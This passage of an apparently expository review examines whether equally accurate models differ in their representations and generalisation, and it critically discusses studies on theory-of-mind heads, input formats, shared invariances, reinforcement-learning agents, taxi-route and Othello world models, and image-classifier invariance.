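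The theory-of-mind study by Sahin and colleagues, discussed earlier, involved a larger change. Besides the stories about outdated beliefs and photographs, it used Python code in which one variable is either an independent copy of another or a second name for it. In all three tasks, the model has to recognise whether something still has its old value after a change. The causal effects of the model's 1,920 attention heads had correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 between tasks.

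The researchers then took the average difference in activation between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task and added it to 22 heads during another. On belief stories, the difference from photograph stories shifted the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits. The difference from belief stories shifted it by 20.9 logits, and the difference from code by 15.6. (A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.) On code, the differences from belief and photograph stories had only 36% and 39% of the effect of the difference from code. The representation was therefore partly shared between prose and code, although Sahin and colleagues had selected the heads for their causal effects, not invariance.

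### Fifteen formats in the final layer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about invariance in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*. They asked Qwen3-32B how many of a logic circuit's outputs would change if one input were flipped. Each circuit appeared in 15 formats, including English prose, Boolean expressions, a matrix of connections and a Petri net (a notation for processes that run in parallel). Accuracy was 100% for Boolean expressions, 88.8% for prose and 13.8% for Petri nets.

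The researchers averaged the model's final-layer vectors over all the tokens in each prompt. The resulting points formed 15 clusters, one for each format. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Format accounted for 96.8% of the variance. Yang, Liu and colleagues infer that the model has no format-independent representation of a logic circuit, reasoning that the clusters would otherwise overlap.

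The clusters are weak evidence for this. The silhouette score was already 0.944 at the embedding layer (layer 0), where the average vector reflects little more than which tokens the prompt contains. A circuit written in prose contains different tokens from one written as a matrix, and the prompts also began with a sentence naming the format. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so the average over the whole prompt could retain much of this difference through to the final layer.

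The final layer is also a poor place to look for invariance. At each position, its vector serves mainly to predict the next token, which in the middle of a matrix is usually another part of the matrix. The vector at the last token would be more informative, especially in the middle layers.

The accuracy results don't fit the inference either. Boolean expressions and a format that lists the gates layer by layer formed separate clusters, but the model solved 100% and 95% of the problems in these formats, so it must have given the same answer in both for at least 95% of the circuits. The formats with very low accuracy also formed tight clusters, so separation between clusters can't explain why some formats were much harder than others.

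As with component P, a strong format signal may hide a weaker signal about the content. A better test would subtract each format's average vector and check whether a circuit in one format is then closest to the same circuit in another. The 3.2% of the variance that lies within formats could be enough for this. Opiełka and colleagues measured concept and format individually, whereas the silhouette score measures only how well the formats separate.

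Some versions may not have been equivalent in practice. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-chat both averaged exactly 21.25% on each of two versions, a partial truth table and a list of constraints, which suggests that both models often fell back on the same default answer. This is perhaps because a table showing how the circuit behaves with its current inputs doesn't necessarily show what happens when an input flips.

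### Correct answers with stories grouped by wording

A model can also group stories differently from how its correct answers would suggest. *Representation-Alignment in Theory-of-Mind Tasks Across Language Models and Agents* (Das, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with LLaMA on stories about false beliefs, irony and faux pas, using triplets as in the odd-one-out task described earlier.

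*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores triplets of pictures using activations. The researchers calculated the similarity of each pair in a triplet, took the most similar pair and checked whether the remaining picture was the one people had chosen as the odd one out.

For example, suppose a character has a false belief about a marble in one story and about a library book in another. A third story repeats the marble story almost word for word, except that the character sees someone move the marble. A model that groups stories by belief would put the two false-belief stories together, while one that groups them by wording would put the two marble stories together.

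Das and colleagues found that the models answered individual questions correctly but grouped the stories by similar wording instead of by belief. This happened with questions about facts, beliefs, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. DeepSeek R1's explicit reasoning did not reliably help. Das and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a fundamental gap between human and AI cognition.

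That interpretation is too strong for a triplet test, which forces a choice and so shows only the strongest similarity. A model could represent beliefs well enough to answer every question while still representing the two marble stories as more alike overall. Sahin and colleagues show that at least one model uses a signal about outdated beliefs that also works in other tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another experiment, in which researchers steered the activations of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B along directions that encoded beliefs. This changed performance even on theory-of-mind tasks that the researchers had not used to find those directions.

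It also matters whether a triplet test uses the model's stated judgement or an answer calculated from its activations. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate levels and compare 32 language models with human judgements of word triplets at both. Agreement with people can also depend on how judgements are compared. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports fairly strong agreement when it compares human and model judgements of sentences directly, but much weaker agreement when it uses RSA to compare which sentences are similar to one another.

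In their maze paper, Li and colleagues cite the theory-of-mind study as showing that equally accurate models can generalise differently. The study's reported findings don't show this, because they contrast the models' correct answers with how the models group stories and don't compare how two equally accurate models perform on new kinds of stories. If anything, DeepSeek R1 and LLaMA were alike, since both grouped stories by wording. The study does support the narrower point that the similarities that dominate a model's representations can't be inferred from its correct answers.

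### Do two models ignore the same changes?

Two models can each be invariant to some changes without being invariant to the same ones. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, devised a test for this using image classifiers. They start with a set of images X and a reference model A. An optimisation procedure alters other images until A represents them almost exactly as it represents those in X. The new set, X′, may look nothing like X to a person. The experimenter then gives both sets to model B and calculates

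S(B | A) = CKA(B(X), B(X′)), where A(X′) ≈ A(X).

Here CKA compares B's representations of two sets of inputs, rather than two models' representations of the same set. A high score means that B also ignores the changes that A ignores. Nanda and colleagues used the measure to study how shared invariances depend on the starting weights, architecture, training objective and training data.

The measure is directional, so S(B | A) and S(A | B) can differ. Suppose a benchmark tests only the topic of a text. Model A represents only topic, while model B represents topic and tone. Both models score 100%. Any two texts that B represents identically have the same topic, so A represents them identically too, and S(A | B) is 1. But two texts that A represents identically may differ in tone, in which case B represents them differently. If B encodes topic and tone equally strongly, and tone in X′ is unrelated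 to tone in X, S(B | A) is 0.5.

B shares all of A's invariances exactly when B's representation can be computed from A's, as B(x) = m(A(x)) for some function m. B can share all of A's invariances without A sharing all of B's. Averaging the scores for the two directions would hide which model is invariant to more changes in the input, so it is better to report both.

The test also inherits the weaknesses of CKA. If B encodes topic three times as strongly as tone, S(B | A) rises to 0.99, although B still distinguishes texts that A treats as identical. A model that ignores almost everything can also score highly, because it will share almost any other model's invariances, so readers need to consider the scores alongside accuracy.

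*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with people in place of the second model. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen layer of a model. Metamers made from the late layers of vision and hearing models were often unrecognisable to people. Changes to the models made their metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the gap between models and people.

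Feather and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise each other's metamers. The metamers that other models often failed to recognise tended to be hard for people to recognise too. This suggests that each model has some invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires. Two models could therefore classify natural images equally well while being invariant to different changes in them, and a benchmark of natural images would not show this.

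Text is harder to use in such tests because a word can't be altered gradually, as a pixel can. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) instead uses interpretable changes that target a particular linguistic ability. Rawal and Toneva looked for changes that didn't affect one model's output and checked whether they affected another's. This required only the models' outputs, so they could compare GPT-2 with commercial models from the InstructGPT family.

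The results again depended on which model's invariances were tested. Large language models shared many of the invariances of models of various sizes, but only other large models shared theirs. A small model may therefore fail to share a large model's invariances simply because it is less capable. The models tested are now old, and the finding doesn't show whether two current models with equal scores ignore the same changes.

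Applying the test to the activations of language models also requires a tolerance. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* that different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token vector in a transformer language model, so a test for exact equality would almost always fail. One option is to count two versions of a question as alike if their activations are much closer to each other than to those of other questions. As component P showed, the result will also depend on whether the experimenter first removes the average effect of format.

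Later researchers have also chosen the changes themselves instead of searching for them. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* compares vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. The two kinds of model were most similar in their middle-to-late layers. This similarity survived changes to only a picture's appearance, but collapsed when the researchers removed objects from the pictures or scrambled the word order of the captions. This suggests that the similarity depends more on content than appearance. But the researchers tested only the changes they had chosen, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore all the same changes.

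## Whether the differences predict how models generalise

Different representations don't always lead to different behaviour. To show that an internal difference predicts generalisation, a researcher would have to choose models that perform similarly, measure the difference before trying a new task, and then find a performance gap on that task that accuracy had not predicted. One pair of models would not be enough, because two models that differ in one measured way usually differ in many others. To show that the representation causes the gap, the researcher would also have to change the representation while keeping everything else the same.

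The experiment on 100 BERT copies described earlier comes fairly close to meeting the first standard, because differences in how the copies represented familiar sentences correlated moderately with differences in their accuracy on HANS. Most other experiments meet only part of that standard.

### Two agents in one maze

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. One training method, DQN, is value-based. The network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The other, PPO, directly adjusts the probability of each action. (PPO also estimates future reward, but only to make these adjustments less noisy.)

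The researchers looked for two ways of grouping an agent's situations, or states. They illustrate the first with a 2×2 grid:

```
top left    goal
start       bottom right
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and gets a reward for reaching the goal. Now reflect the grid in the diagonal from the start to the goal. The top-left and bottom-right squares change places, "up" changes places with "right", and "down" with "left". The grid still works exactly as before, since going right from the top-left square reaches the goal, and so does going up from the bottom-right one. These two squares are equivalent in the structure of the environment. In general, a change g to the states and actions is a symmetry of this kind if

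P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) = P(s, a, s′) and r(g(s), g(a)) = r(s, a),

where P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and r is the reward. An agent that used this symmetry would have to learn 8 values for the grid instead of 16.

The second way is to group states by their best action. From the start, going up and going right are equally good. If the agent goes up, the start belongs with the bottom-right square, where going up is also best. The top-left square is then in a different group, although grouping by structure puts it with the bottom-right square.

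For the main experiment, Halvagal and colleagues used a maze from a study of mice, with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. The DQN and PPO networks took an overhead image of the maze as input and had the same design except for their output layers. Once both solved the maze consistently, the researchers recorded their activations at every position and calculated the cosine similarity for each pair of positions. DQN's activations were similar for structurally equivalent positions but not for positions that shared a best action. PPO's showed the opposite pattern.

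Grouping positions by structure overlaps with grouping them by best action, so the researchers checked whether one could produce the other. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% were structurally equivalent and 30% shared a best action. Among the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were equivalent. PPO's grouping by action therefore can't be a side effect of grouping by structure. However, if PPO grouped positions only by action, the similarity of equivalent pairs should have exceeded the average by nearly half as much as that of same-action pairs did. Equivalent pairs stayed close to the average, so something else, perhaps location in the maze, must also shape PPO's representations.

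DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, because DQN reuses stored experience while PPO learns from the agent's current behaviour. To separate this difference from the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller maze, SARSA grouped positions by structure, as DQN did. This suggests that the objective matters more than the method of data collection. However, the researchers helped SARSA learn by adding rewards based on distance to the goal. Structurally equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have encouraged the grouping.

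DQN may have learned less about structure than the result suggests. Equivalent positions have the same expected reward, so a network that encoded only expected reward would group them too. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence and expected reward coincide in this maze. Comparing positions that have the same expected reward but aren't equivalent would show whether DQN encodes equivalence or only expected reward.

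The contrast was less clear in other games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both networks grouped states by action, but only DQN represented mirror-image states as more alike than random pairs. In Pong, DQN represented mirror images as only slightly more alike than random pairs, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

### Moving the agents to new games

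Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN to transfer better between games that share a mirror symmetry. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer and trained them on another game. The table compares their final scores on the second game with those of agents trained only on that game.

| First game → second game | DQN, second game only | DQN, both games | PPO, second game only | PPO, both games |
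|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Playing another game first raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and PPO's in only one. The score of QRDQN, a variant of DQN, rose in three and fell in two of the five cases where the published figures are consistent.

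This is weak evidence that DQN's representations transfer better. There were only three runs of each kind, and all but one of DQN's gains were smaller than the standard deviation of its scores without training on the first game. DQN also had the largest loss in the table, when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that this is because the two games have mirror symmetries in different directions. But the direction also changes from Breakout to Pong, from Pong to Breakout and from Pong to Space Invaders, and DQN's scores rose in all three cases. When the researchers trained agents on the first game for 200 million steps instead, the effect on the second game was neutral or negative.

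The experiment also does not isolate representation as the cause. The agents were well matched in the maze but not in Pong, where DQN scored 11.78 and PPO 2.12 without training on another game first. Pong was also the only one of the three Atari games in which the researchers examined representations, and they used publicly available networks for this instead of the agents they transferred. DQN and PPO also differ in how they explore and reuse data, which could affect transfer regardless of their representations. Halvagal and colleagues call the link a correlation. They propose training PPO with an extra objective that makes it group states by structure, which would be a much better test.

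### Different routes to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each model received a starting point and a destination and learned to predict the next turn. The models differed in their training routes, which were shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to represent traffic, or random walks.

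Vafa and colleagues' tests resemble the consistency tests discussed earlier, but the equivalent inputs are different routes to the same place. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same further directions after both, which the researchers call compression. If the routes have reached different intersections, the model should allow some directions after one that it doesn't allow after the other, which they call distinction.

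Testing only the next turn can miss serious faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full. Similarly, the random-walk model scored 100% on compression when tested one turn ahead, but 50% when tested on longer continuations.

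The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal turn at random.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
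| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | at least 99% |

The models performed almost equally well until detours were introduced. The new tests, unlike the next-turn test, had already indicated which model was likely to perform well on them.

The same thing happened with two transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both produced only legal games when no one altered their moves, and they scored about equally on older tests of their world models. On compression, the championship model scored 0% and the synthetic one 98%. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic one 97%.

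These comparisons meet most of the first standard, because the models performed equally well on the original task and a separate measurement matched a large gap in their performance on a new one. The comparisons don't show that a faulty internal map caused the gap, because the training data differed too. A detour takes a driver to places that shortest paths never reach but random walks often do. Limited training data could therefore have caused both the low scores on the separate measurement and the failures on the new task.

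The low distinction scores may also partly reflect what the models were trained to do. The test counts a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A model trained on shortest paths should give very low probabilities to legal turns that waste time, even if it has a perfect map. But this can't explain the failures with detours, because those routes contained impossible turns.

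### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model's representations might also affect how it learns a new task from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in limited data in some ways rather than others. A model that has learned the structure of a domain should tend to fill those gaps in ways that fit that structure.

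Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer's predictions for other cases were poor. To find out what rule they followed, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In three of them, the force did not depend on distance at all. When a simple method with access to the true masses and positions made the predictions, the same software recovered Newton's law all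 five times.

A small planet's mass hardly affects its path, and the simulation left out the pull between planets, so even a perfect model of the orbits might not encode m₁. Vafa and colleagues partly address this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training examples. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do depend on both masses. The software still produced the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

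The experiment shows that a transformer can predict orbits accurately without having a representation from which forces are easy to learn. It doesn't compare the transformer with another that predicted orbits equally well, so it can't show which internal differences matter for generalisation.

Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello compare five networks of different designs, all trained to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained each network further on 100 small datasets, in which every board position had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. R is its score for the first and D its score for the second. The researchers combine the two as R/(1 − D), where higher is better. They also trained the networks to answer three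 new questions about the board: which colour has more pieces, whether black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges.

| Network | Legal moves | Probe score, R/(1 − D) | More pieces | Top or bottom | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 85.6% | 96.4% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 1.44 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 2.51 | 93.7% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
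| Transformer | 99.9% | 1.87 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 2.13 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

The last three networks predicted legal moves equally well, but Mamba made about twice as many errors as Mamba-2 on the new task of predicting which colour had more pieces.

Higher probe scores did not predict better transfer. The RNN had the highest probe score and the worst results on all three questions, and Mamba had the highest probe score and the worst results among the three matched networks. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better, but they give the correlations without their signs. Across the five networks and untrained versions of each, the scores in their tables give correlations between probe score and accuracy of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the reported sizes, but the negative signs mean that higher probe scores went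 with worse transfer. An untrained RNN with an extreme probe score accounts for some of this. Among the five pretrained networks alone, the correlations are between −0.6 and −0.7, though five networks are too few to be confident about the direction. Accuracy on legal moves predicted the results better, even though it varied by less than one percentage point.

Another of their results helps explain why legal moves reveal so little about the board. The networks were more likely to give two boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. And when the researchers trained Mamba to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. A network can therefore do almost perfectly on the original task while tracking only part of the board, and networks that track different parts will differ on questions about the rest.

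### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every input. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For one of these pictures, a skull, Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the picture, and the copy looks identical to the original.

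The researchers also drew each hidden neuron's activations as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the activations formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye in the Picbreeder network, whereas in the copy it distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. They also examined combinations of neurons and random changes to many weights at once, in case these revealed organisation that single neurons did not show, but the copy still looked disorganised.

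They call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" and suggest that it makes generalisation, creativity and further learning worse, including in large language models. This is a hypothesis, because neither network had to learn anything new. The experiments with changed weights make the claim about further learning plausible, since training also changes weights. But training changes them in ways that reduce the error, while the experimenters varied one weight at a time or moved in random directions. A more direct test would be to train both networks to draw a winking skull and count the training steps each needs. Braun and colleagues' rewritten networks, discussed earlier, were less robust to changes in their weights but had the same error on new data, so sensitivity to weight changes does not always mean worse generalisation.

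Kumar and colleagues use inconsistent answers as their evidence from language models. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for the two sums, but it might instead have had one procedure that it did not always apply. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but as they point out, that doesn't show whether its internal organisation had improved.

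### Language models

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether a language model groups states by structure or by action. They asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find its way to a goal in a maze with 15 numbered junctions. They presented the maze either as a tree drawn in text characters or as a list of connections in random order. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, after the token that named the starting junction.

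In both formats, junctions with the same best move had similar representations. Structurally equivalent junctions had more similar representations than other junctions at the same depth in the tree only when the model saw the drawing. In four other formats, this effect was weak and appeared mainly when the connections were listed in the order of the tree. The model's representation of the same maze therefore depended on how the researchers presented it. They did not test whether grouping by structure helped the model with a new task. They could test this by moving the goal or blocking a passage and comparing the formats again.

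An earlier paper by Vafa and colleagues compares language models more directly. The researchers gave eight models puzzles about how three people are seated, with clues such as who sits two seats away from whom. When the clues determined the whole arrangement, Llama-3 70B and Qwen 1.5 110B each answered correctly 98% of the time. The researchers then used incomplete sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and asked which further statements could be true. On this compression test, Llama scored 25% and Qwen 53%, a gap of more than four standard errors. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored only 21%. Deciding what remains possible may be harder than solving a complete puzzle, so the low scores don't prove that the models lack a coherent representation. The gap between Llama and Qwen does show that models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency. However, these models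 are now old, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap predicted anything further.

In the later paper, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the size of the force for only 10 of those positions, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to identify the quantity as well as calculate it. The researchers also had not matched the models on a related task.

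None of these experiments links an internal difference between equally accurate language models to a later difference in generalisation.

### When accuracy is enough

Across a wide range of models, accuracy can be a good guide to how they will behave when their inputs change. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 image classifiers on the usual ImageNet validation photographs and seven sets of shifted images, including sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. They rotated each picture or removed its colour and compared the classifier's predictions before and after. If the predicted class stayed the same, the invariance score was

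√(p · p′),

where p and p′ are the classifier's confidence in its two predictions. If the class changed, the score was 0. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give a score of 0.6.

On four of the test sets, the correlation between accuracy and invariance to rotation was between 0.91 and 0.93. Even on two very hard sets, where 83 of the classifiers scored below 20%, correlations for both kinds of change were about 0.88 or higher. Accuracy on familiar pictures is also often a good guide to accuracy on shifted ones. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on more data tended to be more accurate and more invariant on both familiar and shifted pictures. Someone choosing between an old classifier and a much more accurate recent one would rarely need to examine their internal workings.

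The correlation depends on how one measures invariance. Deng and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities a classifier assigns before and after the change. Lower values mean greater invariance, so the correlation with accuracy should be negative. It was −0.86 on one test set but between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three. They argue that this measure is misleading because it can rate a classifier as invariant when it is unconfident both before and after the change. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that their own score partly measures confidence, which may rise with accuracy for reasons other than invariance. Both scores use only the classifiers' outputs, so they don't show whether the internal representations were invariant.

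Even with a correlation of 0.93, models with the same accuracy can differ in invariance. Accuracy accounts for about 86% of the variation in invariance. If the remaining variation is similar at all levels of accuracy, two equally accurate classifiers would typically differ in invariance by about half the standard deviation across the collection. That difference hardly matters when comparing a weak classifier with a strong one, but it could matter when choosing between two strong ones.

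Accuracy is least useful when the new task requires something the benchmark doesn't test. Othello networks, for example, can predict legal moves without keeping track of the whole board. Accuracy also doesn't show differences in what the training data covered. For example, the taxi models found equally good routes until a detour took them off the shortest path.
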